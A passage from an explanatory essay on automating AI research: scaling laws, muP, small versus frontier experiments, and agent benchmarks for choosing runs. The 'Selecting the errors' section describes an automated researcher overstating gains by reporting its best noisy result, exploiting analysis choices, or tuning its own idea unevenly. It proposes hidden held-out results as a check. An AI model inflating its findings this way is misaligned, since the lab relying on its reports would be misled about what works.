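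They chose pre-norm, which is standard practice today, because they gave more weight to the part of the curve near the data and to the difficulty of tuning post-norm. But they already knew that pre-norm was the accepted answer. An automated researcher told to pick the design with the lowest forecast loss at frontier scale could have used separate values of L∞ and picked post-norm from the same runs.

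### From loss to useful abilities

A lab wants a model that can write code or answer questions, and low loss is only a proxy for those abilities. It is a good proxy as long as the training data stay the same. Models with the same loss then have about the same abilities, even if their sizes or architectures differ, according to earlier work that Lourie and colleagues rely on. So a design that reaches every loss with less compute is better, and the lab doesn't need to forecast test scores.

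Test scores are hard to forecast. One study found that as few as 39% of downstream tasks (tests of what a trained model can do) scale reliably. On others, scores jump suddenly, get worse with size, or get worse and then recover.

The loss stops being a good stand-in when the data change. Adding a lot of computer code to the training text might leave the loss on ordinary prose unchanged or slightly worse, yet make the model much better at programming. Lourie and colleagues therefore restrict their method to research that changes the model and keeps the data fixed. König and colleagues cite several works in which scaling laws for model and dataset size held only while the mix of training data stayed the same. They also cite evidence that small-model tests for choosing data can fail once other training settings change. An automated researcher looking for better data would have to use test scores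 instead, and small models do little better than guessing on many tests.

Reinforcement learning needs a different curve, because the usual measure is a pass rate, which can't rise above 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped one:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B is the steepness of the climb. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours and closely predicted the next 50,000. They did the same for a larger model, fitting up to 16,000 chip-hours and predicting up to 45,000.

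The ceiling matters because a method can improve quickly at first but end with a lower score. Suppose two methods both start at a pass rate of 0.20 and have B equal to 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.50 and gets halfway from its starting rate to that ceiling after 1,000 chip-hours. The second has a ceiling of 0.61 and needs 4,000 chip-hours to get halfway. After 4,000 hours, the first method leads by 0.44 to 0.41, but after 16,000 it trails by 0.48 to 0.53. A lab that stopped at 4,000 hours and compared scores would pick the wrong method, while a good fit would show that the second has the higher ceiling.

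Khatri and colleagues found that using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Several popular adjustments, such as changing the order in which the model sees problems, mainly affected how quickly it reached the ceiling.

These forecasts are for a longer run of the same model, so they don't predict what would happen in a bigger one. To use them to improve its frontier model, a lab would have to train that model through half of a long run, which is a large experiment. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used fitted curves to predict performance later in training, and found that the reliability of these predictions varied with the mix of training problems and the subject of the test. They also gave a Qwen model and a Gemma model the same reinforcement learning on mathematics. Both improved at mathematics,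 but their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. A result from one model family may therefore be little help in predicting side effects in another, even when the two models are about the same size.

### Carrying settings to a wider model

Testing an idea at a series of model sizes requires good settings at each size, and a full search at every size would soon take too much compute. Maximal update parametrization, or muP, reduces the searching with a set of rules for rescaling a network's settings as the network gets wider, so that the learning rate that works best in a narrow model stays about right in a wide one. Width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model.

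Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived the rules while studying infinitely wide networks. In 2022, they and their colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion, which beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model.

To see where the rules come from, suppose a lab has found that a learning rate of 0.004 is best at width 256 and wants to train a model 16 times wider, at width 4,096.

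A hidden layer calculates each output by multiplying every input by a weight and adding the results. AdamW, a common training algorithm, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, whether the error signal is strong or weak. If all the moves push an output in the same direction, and the inputs have a size of about 1, the output changes by about the width times the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.004, that change is about 1 at width 256 and about 16 at width 4,096, which is enough to make training unstable. Dividing the learning rate by 16 for the wider model brings the change back to about 1.

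The embedding layer has no such sum, because it only looks up each token's list of numbers. Making the list longer doesn't make any single number change faster, so the learning rate should stay at 0.004. The same goes for normalisation layers, which rescale each number separately.

The random starting weights need adjusting too. A sum of 16 times as many random terms has 16 times the variance, so the hidden layers' starting weights are given one-sixteenth the variance. muP divides the variance of the output layer's starting weights by 16 squared, because training aligns the layer's inputs with its weights, and the sum then grows faster with the number of terms than a random sum would.

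Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, by an amount that depends on the learning rate times a decay coefficient. When the learning rate in the hidden layers falls by a factor of 16, the coefficient has to rise by the same factor to keep the shrinkage constant.

*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) compares muP with a standard rule that lowers the learning rate equally in all layers. For this example, the two give the following settings, where v is the starting variance at width 256.

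| Setting | Width 256 | Width 4,096, standard rule | Width 4,096, muP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, hidden layers | 0.004 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| Learning rate, output layer | 0.004 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| Learning rate, embedding | 0.004 | 0.00025 | 0.004 |
| Learning rate, normalisation | 0.004 | 0.00025 | 0.004 |
| Starting variance, hidden layers | v | v/16 | v/16 |
| Starting variance, output layer | v | v/16 | v/256 |
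| Weight decay, hidden layers | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Each attention head scores how relevant earlier tokens are. muP also divides these scores by the head's size instead of the square root of its size. For a head of size 64, it divides by 64 rather than 8.

With the same number of layers, the wide model has about 256 times as many parameters in its hidden layers. If both models are trained on the same amount of text, the lab can try over 200 learning rates on the narrow model with the compute needed for one run on the wide one.

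Much of muP may be unnecessary. Kalra and Barkeshli trained models with all 16 combinations of the four differences between muP and the standard rule (embedding rate, normalisation rate, output variance and attention scores). Nearly all of the benefit came from the embedding's learning rate. With that one correction, the standard rule transferred settings about as well as full muP. Training became unstable when the embedding's rate was too low, which is surprising because a slow layer would be expected only to delay learning.

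### Where the transfer rules fail

The theory behind muP covers width, and frontier models also have more layers, train for longer and often have a different internal structure.

The oldest problem in predicting large-model results from small models is depth, the number of layers. Kalra and Barkeshli kept depth fixed in all their experiments, which went up to about 1 billion parameters. Kim, Lee and colleagues did the same in *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026), which describes how the Korean company Kakao chose the learning rate for a large model. They did so because earlier work had found transfer across depth to be highly unstable. Researchers have since proposed rules for depth as well, but a lab that follows Kakao's method has to give its small models as many layers as the large one, which makes them awkwardly narrow.

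The derivation of muP assumes that the number of training steps stays the same as width grows, but labs train larger models on more text. If text grows in proportion to parameters, a model 16 times wider trains for about 256 times as many steps. The best learning rate changes with the length of the run.

Weight decay can make it harder to carry a learning rate over from a small model to a large one. Kalra and Barkeshli measured how much harm a small error in the learning rate does as models get wider. Without weight decay, the harm shrank with width under most versions of the scaling rules. This benefit largely disappeared when they trained larger models on proportionally more text and used stronger weight decay. With a fixed number of steps, weight decay made the results easier to predict but raised the final loss. Scaling weight decay differently helped with the learning rate but didn't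 solve the problem.

The evidence on mixture-of-experts models conflicts. These models, which include most of the largest open ones, contain many sub-networks called experts and use only a few for each token. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared muP with the simpler method of measuring the best learning rate in several small models and fitting a curve to the results. For the simpler method, they trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters. In their fitted curve, the best learning rate falls by about 14% each time the model doubles in size and by 22% each time the data double. For muP, they tuned a 2-billion-parameter model and added published rules for depth, weight decay and training length.

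They then used both methods to train models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The fitted law gave better results at both sizes. After a final stage of training on high-quality text, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% with the fitted law and 42.2% with muP on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On a Chinese equivalent, it scored 42.8% with the fitted law and 40.6% with muP. They had changed only the width to reach 4 billion parameters, so depth can't explain the result at that size.

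Zhou and colleagues think newer designs have removed much of the problem that muP solves. Their models use QK-Norm, which normalises the quantities that go into the attention scores. The standard rules showed no sign of instability as these models widened, but when QK-Norm was left out, the attention scores grew with width, as Yang and Hu's theory predicts. Zhou and colleagues also searched for a separate learning rate for each type of layer and found almost no gain, even for the embedding. This is hard to reconcile with Kalra and Barkeshli's result, and it suggests that the embedding's importance depends on the rest of the design.

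Kim and colleagues at Kakao had more success with a different training algorithm, Muon, and a version of muP adapted to models that gain experts as they widen. The best learning rate stayed the same from 0.6 billion to 30.7 billion parameters, whereas it shifted under the standard rules. To account for training length, they measured the best rate in small models at several points early in training, fitted a curve, and extended it to 10 trillion tokens. The resulting rate trained a model with 155 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, without trouble. That run took about 98 times as much compute as all the small runs used to fit the curve combined. Searching over model sizes as well would have made the small runs take nearly five times as much compute.

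One successful run at that size shows that the learning rate was good enough, but not that it was the best available, because Kakao didn't train a second 155-billion-parameter model to compare. The two teams also agree on more than their conclusions suggest, since both relied on a fitted curve for training length, where muP's theory doesn't help.

muP reduces the compute needed for tuning, but researchers still have to repeat the search on a small model for each new architecture. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing*, Hou, Graham and Yurtsever (2026) propose a method that may avoid these repeated searches. They split each pair of linked weight matrices into directions, which keep a fixed length, and separate scale factors. The learning rate for the directions then depends only on the shape of the matrices. They chose the constants for this rule once, on small image-recognition models, and used them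 unchanged in language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. The results were competitive with those of an ordinary model tuned separately at each size. If such a rule holds for larger models and more unusual designs, an automated researcher could try thousands of architectures without tuning each one.

### What automated researchers could do better

One argument for automating this research is that people leave out much of the work. Kalra and Barkeshli ran each configuration only once because they had so many to cover. Zhou and colleagues didn't have the compute to find out how far their laws extend. Most researchers try a handful of settings where they need hundreds. Compute is part of the reason, but a model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one chip, so 256 of them take less than eleven chip-days. At that size, people usually run out of patience before compute,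 because someone has to set up the runs, check them and notice when something has gone wrong. Automated researchers can do much more of this work without tiring.

AI systems can also look for better scaling laws by trying many formulas, whereas people mostly reuse the same few. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?*, collected more than 5,000 training experiments from published work and turned them into seven forecasting tasks. Existing AI agents struggled to find accurate formulas. The team's own system, SLDAgent, improves the formula and its fitting procedure jointly, by producing variations and building on the better ones. Its laws predicted larger runs more accurately than the established human ones on all seven tasks.

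Better forecasts would give labs more reason to test ideas on small models first. If results at each model size reliably predicted results at larger sizes than they do now, a lab would need fewer large runs to check an idea, and small runs would yield more useful information for the compute they use.

SLDAgent was given its data, but a researcher has to decide which experiments to run. *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current AI agents on this, using 30 tasks built from records of real training runs. In one version, the agent saw all the results for the smaller runs and had to predict the results of larger ones. In the other, it saw only a list of possible experiments and the resources each would use, mostly measured in FLOP, and had to request each result. There was no limit on the total, but the agents knew that the researchers would report it alongside their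 accuracy.

The measure was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average of the true values. With all the data, the agents' median scores were almost identical, between 0.72 and 0.75. When they had to buy the data, the medians fell to between 0.24 and 0.57. The share of runs that did no better than predicting the average, or failed to produce a score, rose from 11% to 32%. The agents did worse because they chose their experiments poorly, not because they bought results step by step, since agents that bought everything did about as well as those that had received everything.

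The agents preferred cheap experiments. On average, they spent between 8% and 44% of what the full list would have cost, depending on the agent. Cheap experiments are mostly small, and several scaling laws can fit the same cluster of small runs but disagree completely at larger sizes. In one task, DeepSeek V4 Pro bought eight results in each of four cheap series of models and only two early results in each of 14 others. It assumed, without checking, that all the series improved at the same rate. Its predictions had an R² of −10.8, and the 14 series with only two results accounted for 96% of the error. A few larger runs in those series could have exposed the mistake.

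Low spending alone doesn't explain the failures, since the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, typically spent only 4% of the full price. The benchmark is also hard, because Meng and colleagues kept only tasks on which a standard power law did poorly. Still, the result casts some doubt on the idea that agents will simply do small-scale research better than people. Good forecasts depend on spreading runs across a wide range of sizes, and most of these agents didn't spread theirs well.

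### Selecting the errors

A forecast that works for one design can fail when an agent uses it to choose among thousands. Using the invented losses again, suppose an agent tests 1,000 new designs that are all exactly as good as the old one. It trains each at 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, and chance shifts every measured loss by about 0.01. If the agent picks the design with the lowest loss at 100 units, that design will look about 0.03 better than it is. If it instead fits a law to each design's losses and picks the lowest forecast at 100,000 units, the winner will look about 0.3 better than it is, which is three times the real gain from another tenfold increase in compute at that scale.

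An agent can cause this without cheating, just by reporting the best result it found. Choices in the analysis give it further chances, as the normalisation test showed, because switching from a shared L∞ to separate ones can change the winner. The agent can also tune the designs unevenly. If it tries 256 settings for its own idea and four for the old design, it will usually find an improvement at small sizes, even if the idea is worthless.

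Even careful human work can leave it unclear whether a gain in small models will hold in large ones. In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, Apte (2026) reduces weight decay as the learning rate falls, which speeds up training in mixture-of-experts models with 72 million to 930 million parameters. The gain generally grows with size, and the largest model reached the same loss in about 30% fewer steps. Apte suggests that frontier training could benefit substantially if the trend continues. The trend may well continue, but the old and new methods used identical settings, so part of the gain could come from settings that happened to suit the new one. Automated researchers could produce hundreds of such results a week, and a lab would have to decide which trends to believe.

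Other substitutes that save compute can mislead in the same way. König and colleagues describe methods that estimate a model's score on a long test from a small sample of the questions. These estimates fail for the most capable models, so an agent that used them to choose a model could overlook the best one it had. König and colleagues also point to privacy research that saves compute by fine-tuning a finished model on private data several times instead of pretraining on the data once. Models tend to forget text that appears only once, early in training, so the fine-tuning experiments exaggerate how much pretrained models leak.

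Labs can limit the damage by hiding some results from the agent. Lourie and colleagues' division of model sizes is a good example to follow. The agent fits its laws on small models and commits to a forecast before it sees the result from a larger one. Each forecast needs a new hidden result, since an agent that retries against the same one will eventually pass by luck. The hidden result also has to come from a large enough model, because small runs alone can't establish that a trend continues. If an agent's forecasts keep failing this test, the lab has good reason to run more of its experiments close to full size, even though small ones take less compute.

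## Improvements that small models do not show

A lab that uses a scale ladder drops any idea that fails in a small model. If the most valuable ideas tend to fail there, the lab will miss them, while a lab that searches directly on its largest models will find them.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson argues that this has been the pattern so far, and that the largest advances in language models needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The article presents a study by a team at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, where Josephson manages research. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues sorted well-known improvements into compute-dependent ones, which mainly help large models, and compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every size. The team estimated most of the gains from published results.

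| Improvement | What it does | Estimated compute-equivalent gain | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Relates all tokens to each other at once | 20–50 | Dependent |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only some sub-networks for each token | 7–11 | Dependent |
| Sparse attention | Looks at only some of the earlier tokens | 4.8–7 | Dependent |
| Multi-query attention | Shares stored data between attention heads | 1 | Dependent |
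| Rotary position embedding | Encodes word order by rotating each token's numbers | 1.7 | Independent |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps numbers in a workable range | 1.67 | Independent |
| FlashAttention | Moves less data within the chip | 1, but 2–4 times faster | Independent |

Josephson gives a range of 10 to 50 for the transformer at large scale, and attributes perhaps 99% of the total gain so far to compute-dependent improvements.

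The team also trained small versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, for 50,000 steps each. They counted how many steps each modified model needed to match the unmodified model's final loss. A model with all three compute-independent improvements needed about 14,400 steps, a 3.5-fold gain.

These tests only weakly support the theory. Josephson's article describes one model with about 165 million parameters, but the paper lists two, with about 50 million and 110 million, and the 3.5-fold gain was in the smaller one. The same three improvements gave only a 1.8-fold gain in the larger model, although they were supposed to help equally at every size. From the smaller model to the larger, the reported gain rose from 0.67 to 0.93 for multi-query attention and from 0.52 to 0.96 for sparse attention. But the paper also lists lower losses for both changes than for the ordinary model at the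 larger size, which would make the gains there greater than 1.

The team did not compare the transformer with its predecessors or test mixture of experts, so the figures for the largest gains in the table come entirely from the literature. Josephson acknowledges that the sorting relied on published work rather than tests at many sizes, and that the study left out post-training and changes to the data.

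### What the original papers used

One reply to Josephson is that an improvement can be small in a small model, as long as small runs reveal that it will be large in larger models. According to this reply, researchers found the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention in runs of about 10^19 FLOP. That is about seven hours of computation on one H100 chip, or one fifty-millionth of the compute for Grok 4.

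The transformer fits this account well. For *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues trained two transformers to translate. The smaller took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP. The larger took 2.3 × 10^19, or three and a half days on eight chips of the time. From English to German, the smaller one scored 27.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The best earlier single model had scored 26.0 with six times the compute. From English to French, the smaller transformer scored 38.1, below the best earlier single model's 40.6, but the larger one scored 41.8 with a fifth of that model's compute.

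Sanderson and colleagues got their estimate of 20 to 50 from these same runs by dividing the compute of rival ensembles, which combine several separately trained models, by that of the transformers. Compared with the best single models, the factor is only five or six, though the transformers also scored higher. In both comparisons, the gain that Josephson attributes to large scale already appeared at around 10^19 FLOP.

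But these runs weren't clearly small by the standards of 2017. The larger transformer used about a fiftieth of the compute of the biggest translation ensemble. The smaller one used less than a hundredth of that ensemble's compute, but about a forty-fifth of what the most compute-intensive single model used. The transformer's history shows that a major advance can need little compute in absolute terms, but not that such advances appear at a hundredth of frontier compute.

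Mixture of experts worked with even less training compute. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) placed a layer of experts between two layers of an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. They added experts while keeping the computation per word roughly constant. With 4,096 experts, the model had 24% lower perplexity than ordinary models that used the same computation per word. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. Judging by its training time and chip speed, the model took about 6 × 10^17 FLOP to train. It was small only in compute, because it had 4.3 billion parameters.

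The advantage of mixture of experts also seems to grow with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies in which it does, though their estimates of its size differ. The gain is 7 times at 10^22 FLOP in one study and 20 times at 10^20 FLOP in the other.

Multi-query attention is a poor example for Josephson's side, because it is meant to make finished models run faster, and the Chicago team tested its effect on training. The speedup was obvious in a small model when someone measured it. Sanderson and colleagues report that Noam Shazeer's original 2019 experiments found almost no change in translation quality or training speed, but the part of the model that writes the translation took 3.8 microseconds per token instead of 46.

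Researchers can also calculate the benefit in a large model without training it. A language model stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token, in every layer and for every attention head. With 80 layers, 64 heads per layer, 128 numbers per list and two bytes per number, this takes 2.6 megabytes per token, or 262 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens. Multi-query attention stores one pair of lists for all 64 heads in a layer, which cuts the total to about 4 gigabytes.

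The original papers largely support the reply, but the three examples may not be typical. They are unusually large single advances, which are the easiest kind to notice in a small experiment. The historical record also leaves out ideas that failed in small runs and were then abandoned by their inventors, and we can't tell from the published successes how many of these there were.

### Gains that follow a trend

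In a larger study, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how the transformer's advantage changes with compute. An earlier estimate held that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers tried to reproduce this gain in small models by adding and removing individual improvements. Most gave less than a twofold gain. Together they made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, well below the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains. Even with published estimates for better data, mixture of experts and better ways of splitting text into tokens, the total gain was under 100 times.

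They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, all below 30 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each type. They took the irreducible loss to be 1.9. Above that floor, the fitted losses were:

LSTM: 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

Early transformer: 74.9 · C^(−0.089)

Setting the two equal gives the transformer's gain, which is the factor by which an LSTM's compute must exceed C to match a transformer trained with C:

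gain ≈ 0.000077 · C^0.328

The transformer's gain roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, from about 6 at 10^15 FLOP to about 29 at 10^17, 130 at 10^19 and 1,300 at 10^22. A test at the smallest of these budgets would show that the transformer is a useful improvement, but not how much larger the improvement becomes with more compute.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of compute for a large training run in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times from all the improvements they considered. Two changes whose benefits depend on the amount of compute made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale: the move from LSTMs to transformers and the correction to how labs divide compute between parameters and data. In models trained with 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be only 20 times.

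The exact totals are very uncertain. The largest of these models takes roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train, so the extrapolation spans a factor of more than 60,000, far beyond the range that Lourie and colleagues found workable. If the curves stay fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total falls to 485 when the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller and rises to 35,860 when it is 25% larger. Gundlach and colleagues also found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, and they accept that better tuning might narrow the gap.

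Josephson is right that most of the gain the study measured appears only with a lot of compute. But the gain was already growing in models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so a researcher who compared the slopes could have seen that the transformer's advantage would keep growing. Gundlach and colleagues similarly conclude that researchers should check how an improvement changes with scale. They add that some algorithms might make small models worse and large ones better.

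Their other compute-dependent change, the replacement of Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 rule with the 2022 rule, shows how a trend found in small experiments can mislead. The 2020 rule led labs to train large models on too little text. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, following it instead of the 2022 rule wastes about 1% of the compute at 10^19 FLOP, but at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP it multiplies the compute needed by 3.7. Researchers comparing the two rules directly at the smaller budget would have seen almost no difference. Later work traced the error to the small sizes of the models, to parameters that Kaplan and colleagues hadn't counted, and to a warm-up period that stayed the same length in every run. Careful researchers could have caught the last two mistakes without larger models.

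Some changes are valuable mainly because they stop large runs from failing. If small models don't have the problem that a change fixes, the change can't improve their scores. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined public model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025 in training runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. At that budget, newer designs gave a gain of 3.7 and newer data a gain of 12. Patel and Han warn that this doesn't mean the design work mattered less, because they think its main contribution was to make larger scale usable by preventing unstable training and memory shortages.

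Researchers can sometimes see such a problem coming, though. Zhou and colleagues found that attention scores grew with model width when they left out QK-Norm, a warning sign that appeared before training broke down. An automated researcher that recorded hundreds of internal measurements at each model size, as well as the loss, might catch more of these problems.

Small models can also exaggerate an improvement. Patel and Han suspect that carefully selecting training text matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for poor text. Forethought's notes cite a study in which filtering the data helped at low compute but helped less as compute grew, until not filtering worked better. Here too, the trend across scales is more informative than the result at any one scale.

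### Gains that need a capable model

A trend is useful only if small models show an effect that can be measured. One researcher whom Forethought interviewed said that some techniques don't work at all at small scale. The examples were generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes fake images and another tries to spot them, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. The researcher thought that RLHF might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4.

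Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is the clearest case. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If every attempt fails, training has nothing to reinforce. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) attributes the method's recent success partly to better starting models, which now succeed often enough to earn some reward without special help.

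To see why this can look like a sudden threshold, suppose each problem takes 20 steps, all of which must be right, and the model gets 16 attempts at it.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Problems with at least one success, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 0.02 |
| 70% | 0.08% | 13 |
| 90% | 12% | 874 |

Accuracy on each step rises steadily, but useful feedback goes from almost none to plenty. A lab that tried reinforcement learning on the first model would see no improvement and might abandon the method. If it tried two or three models like that one, the trend would be flat at zero, and no curve fitted to it would predict that the third model in the table would succeed.

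The lab could still predict when the method would start to work, if it knew what to measure. It could track the small model's accuracy on single steps, count its rare successes over a million attempts, or give it easier problems. These measurements would show when training could begin, but not how much the model would gain from it or what new abilities would follow. The lab would also need to have already thought of the method and to understand why it fails.

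The evidence for a threshold in reinforcement learning is only suggestive. Forethought's notes report several studies in which small models stopped improving at a far lower level than larger ones, or never learned a wide enough range of behaviour. Gundlach and colleagues measured how the gain from the transformer depends on compute, but nobody has done the same for reinforcement learning. This would be hard, because the result also depends on the data and on every earlier stage of training.

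A threshold doesn't have to be near the frontier. Khatri and colleagues got useful scaling curves for reinforcement learning from a model with 8 billion parameters. Pretraining such a model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, or one seven-hundredth of the compute for Grok 4. So a lab can now study reinforcement learning in models that are small by frontier standards, even if it couldn't when the method was new. The next technique of this kind will be difficult to test on small models if it needs a capability that only the latest models have.

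That case is also the worst for safety research, because researchers could not study a weaker version of the mechanism first, as they can when a gain grows smoothly.

Forethought's interviewees disagreed about how much smaller experiments would speed up research, perhaps partly because they had different expectations about how often improvements show up in small models. Their estimates ranged from 5% to tenfold. In between, one researcher expected 15–20%, and another thought smaller experiments would help more than eliminating every bug, which they estimated would give a speed-up of 1.5 to 2 times. The fifth said only that smaller experiments would speed things up massively.

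### Mid-sized runs

Labs can also test ideas on models between tiny and frontier scale. Davidson had pointed out that algorithmic progress didn't slow down as near-frontier experiments became rarer. Josephson replied that this was because "small" experiments had themselves become large. Leading labs could run them on dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is probably enough to identify promising compute-dependent ideas without constant frontier runs. Two hundred H100s provide about 10^23 FLOP in two weeks, which is one five-thousandth of the compute for Grok 4 but about 4,000 times what the larger of the original transformers used.

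In a 2025 interview quoted by Sanderson and colleagues, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described a scale ladder that includes medium-sized runs. Dean hoped that automation would make the process a hundred times faster, but that would also speed up the rejection of ideas that only help with more compute.

A lab can catch these improvements by promoting ideas based on their trend as well as their score. Suppose an idea has a gain of 0.7 at 10^19 FLOP, which means it wastes compute, but the gain grows by 30% with each tenfold increase in compute. The idea breaks even between 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP and reaches a gain of 4.4 at 10^26. A lab using a strict ladder would reject it at 10^19 FLOP. A lab that tested every idea up to 10^21 FLOP before rejecting any would see it overtake the old design.

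Compute limits how far a lab can keep testing ideas that show no improvement in small models. Testing 9,000 ideas once each at 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP takes about 2% of the compute used for Grok 4. Adding a test of every idea at 10^22 raises the total to 20%, and adding another at 10^23 raises it to the equivalent of two Grok 4 runs. A sensible lab would therefore test every idea at the smaller sizes and keep the 10^23 FLOP runs for those with a good score, a rising trend or a convincing theoretical reason to need a larger model.

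Noise makes a slow trend hard to see over a narrow range of model sizes. In the invented losses used earlier, going from 100 to 1,000 units of compute lowers the loss by 0.29. At that rate, a 30% rise in an idea's gain changes its lead over the old design by about 0.03. Measuring that change takes four runs, two for each design, and if each has an error of 0.01, the combined error is 0.02. The lab would need repeated runs or a wider range of sizes to be confident that the gain had changed.

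When an improvement's gain grows with scale, larger runs make it easier to recognise. Forethought's notes give the example of a world that had never discovered the transformer. At 2026 budgets, even a badly built one would be so far ahead of an LSTM that researchers could hardly miss it, even with less judgement. But between 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, the transformer's estimated gain rises from 29 to 1,300 while each test takes 100,000 times as much compute, and a gain of 29 is already unmistakable. For improvements that follow a trend, the best size for a test is the smallest at which the effect stands out from the noise, and for most ideas that is far below the frontier.

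Mid-sized runs can reveal the size at which a method starts to work only if they include models that large. They would now be large enough to show that reinforcement learning on mathematics works, but they would miss a method that needs the abilities of the newest model. To find such a method, a lab has to experiment on its best models, though it doesn't necessarily have to train a new one from scratch each time.

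## Two ways to skip small training runs

A lab can avoid small training runs by testing ideas on a frontier model it has already trained, or by predicting results without running the experiments. Human researchers do both, but automated researchers can try far more prompts and judge far more ideas in a day.

### Experiments on a finished model

Once a lab has pretrained a model, a test on it may need only some inference or a short training run. For a model the size of Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, training takes the usual six operations per active parameter per token, and inference takes about two. Reinforcement learning takes about eight, because the model first generates its attempts and then trains on them.

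The table compares four hypothetical tests on such a model with a real from-scratch training run of one of the 48-billion-parameter models that Moonshot used to compare attention designs. The chip-hours are based on H100s running at 40% of peak speed, which is optimistic for inference.

| Test | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt, 1,000 attempts at tasks | 50 million | 1 × 10^19 | 7 |
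| Fine-tuning | 100 million | 6 × 10^19 | 44 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 billion | 4 × 10^21 | 2,900 |
| New attention layers in a saved copy | 30 billion | 1.9 × 10^22 | 13,000 |
| Moonshot's model, from scratch | 1.4 trillion | 2.5 × 10^22 | 18,000 |

The prompt test and the fine-tuning run each take less compute than the largest budget on the ArchSpace ladder. The attention test uses a far larger model than Moonshot's run but still takes less compute.

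All four tests use far less than a hundredth of frontier compute, as little as many of the runs on a scale ladder. But the model is full-sized, so safety researchers get no weaker version to study.

The chip-hours also don't measure how many chips each test needs at once. At one byte per parameter, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters fill the memory of about 35 H100s. Ordinary training with AdamW needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or about 560 chips. A university group with a hundred chips could therefore run the prompt test but not the last two, even with the model's weights and plenty of time.

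The cheapest tests change the prompt or the harness instead of the model's weights. The harness is the software that gives a model tools, stores its notes and determines when it should stop. A small model can partly stand in for a large one in these tests. *Harness^2* (2026) refined a harness on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a cheaper model, and used it unchanged with three others. All three improved, but GLM-5 gained 17.3 points on coding tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 only 2.6. In *MemoHarness* (2026), a harness developed with GPT-5.3-Codex also helped all six other models tested, by 3.8 to 23.3 points.

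A harness that raises a model's average score can still lower its score on some tasks. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), a harness developed for GPT-5.4 improved Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 3.8 points overall, but it raised the score by 18.1 points on tasks from one software project and lowered it by 10.5 on tasks from another. The survey *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) describes frequent cases in which the best harness for one model family hurts another's performance, because models differ in how they format requests to tools, follow instructions not to do something, and decide when to stop. Automatic checks and memory stores carry over between models much better than prompt wording does. The highest scores come from developing the harness with the model that will use it.

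A lab could therefore develop the general parts of a harness on a small model and finish it on the large one. Small models may not make the search easier, since *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) found less capable models harder to optimise. The main reason to use them is that they are cheaper to run, which matters because a full test of an agent involves many long tasks.

Fine-tuning costs more than small training runs, and small models are useful for checking data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Beam's developers still used them for midtraining, a stage of further training on selected data after the main pretraining. They had many small datasets to check, so they tested each in shorter runs on smaller models. Half the text in each test came from the previous large run's mixture and half from the new dataset. They also made training exactly repeatable, which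 helped them trace sudden jumps in the loss to bad batches of data and build filters to catch such batches.

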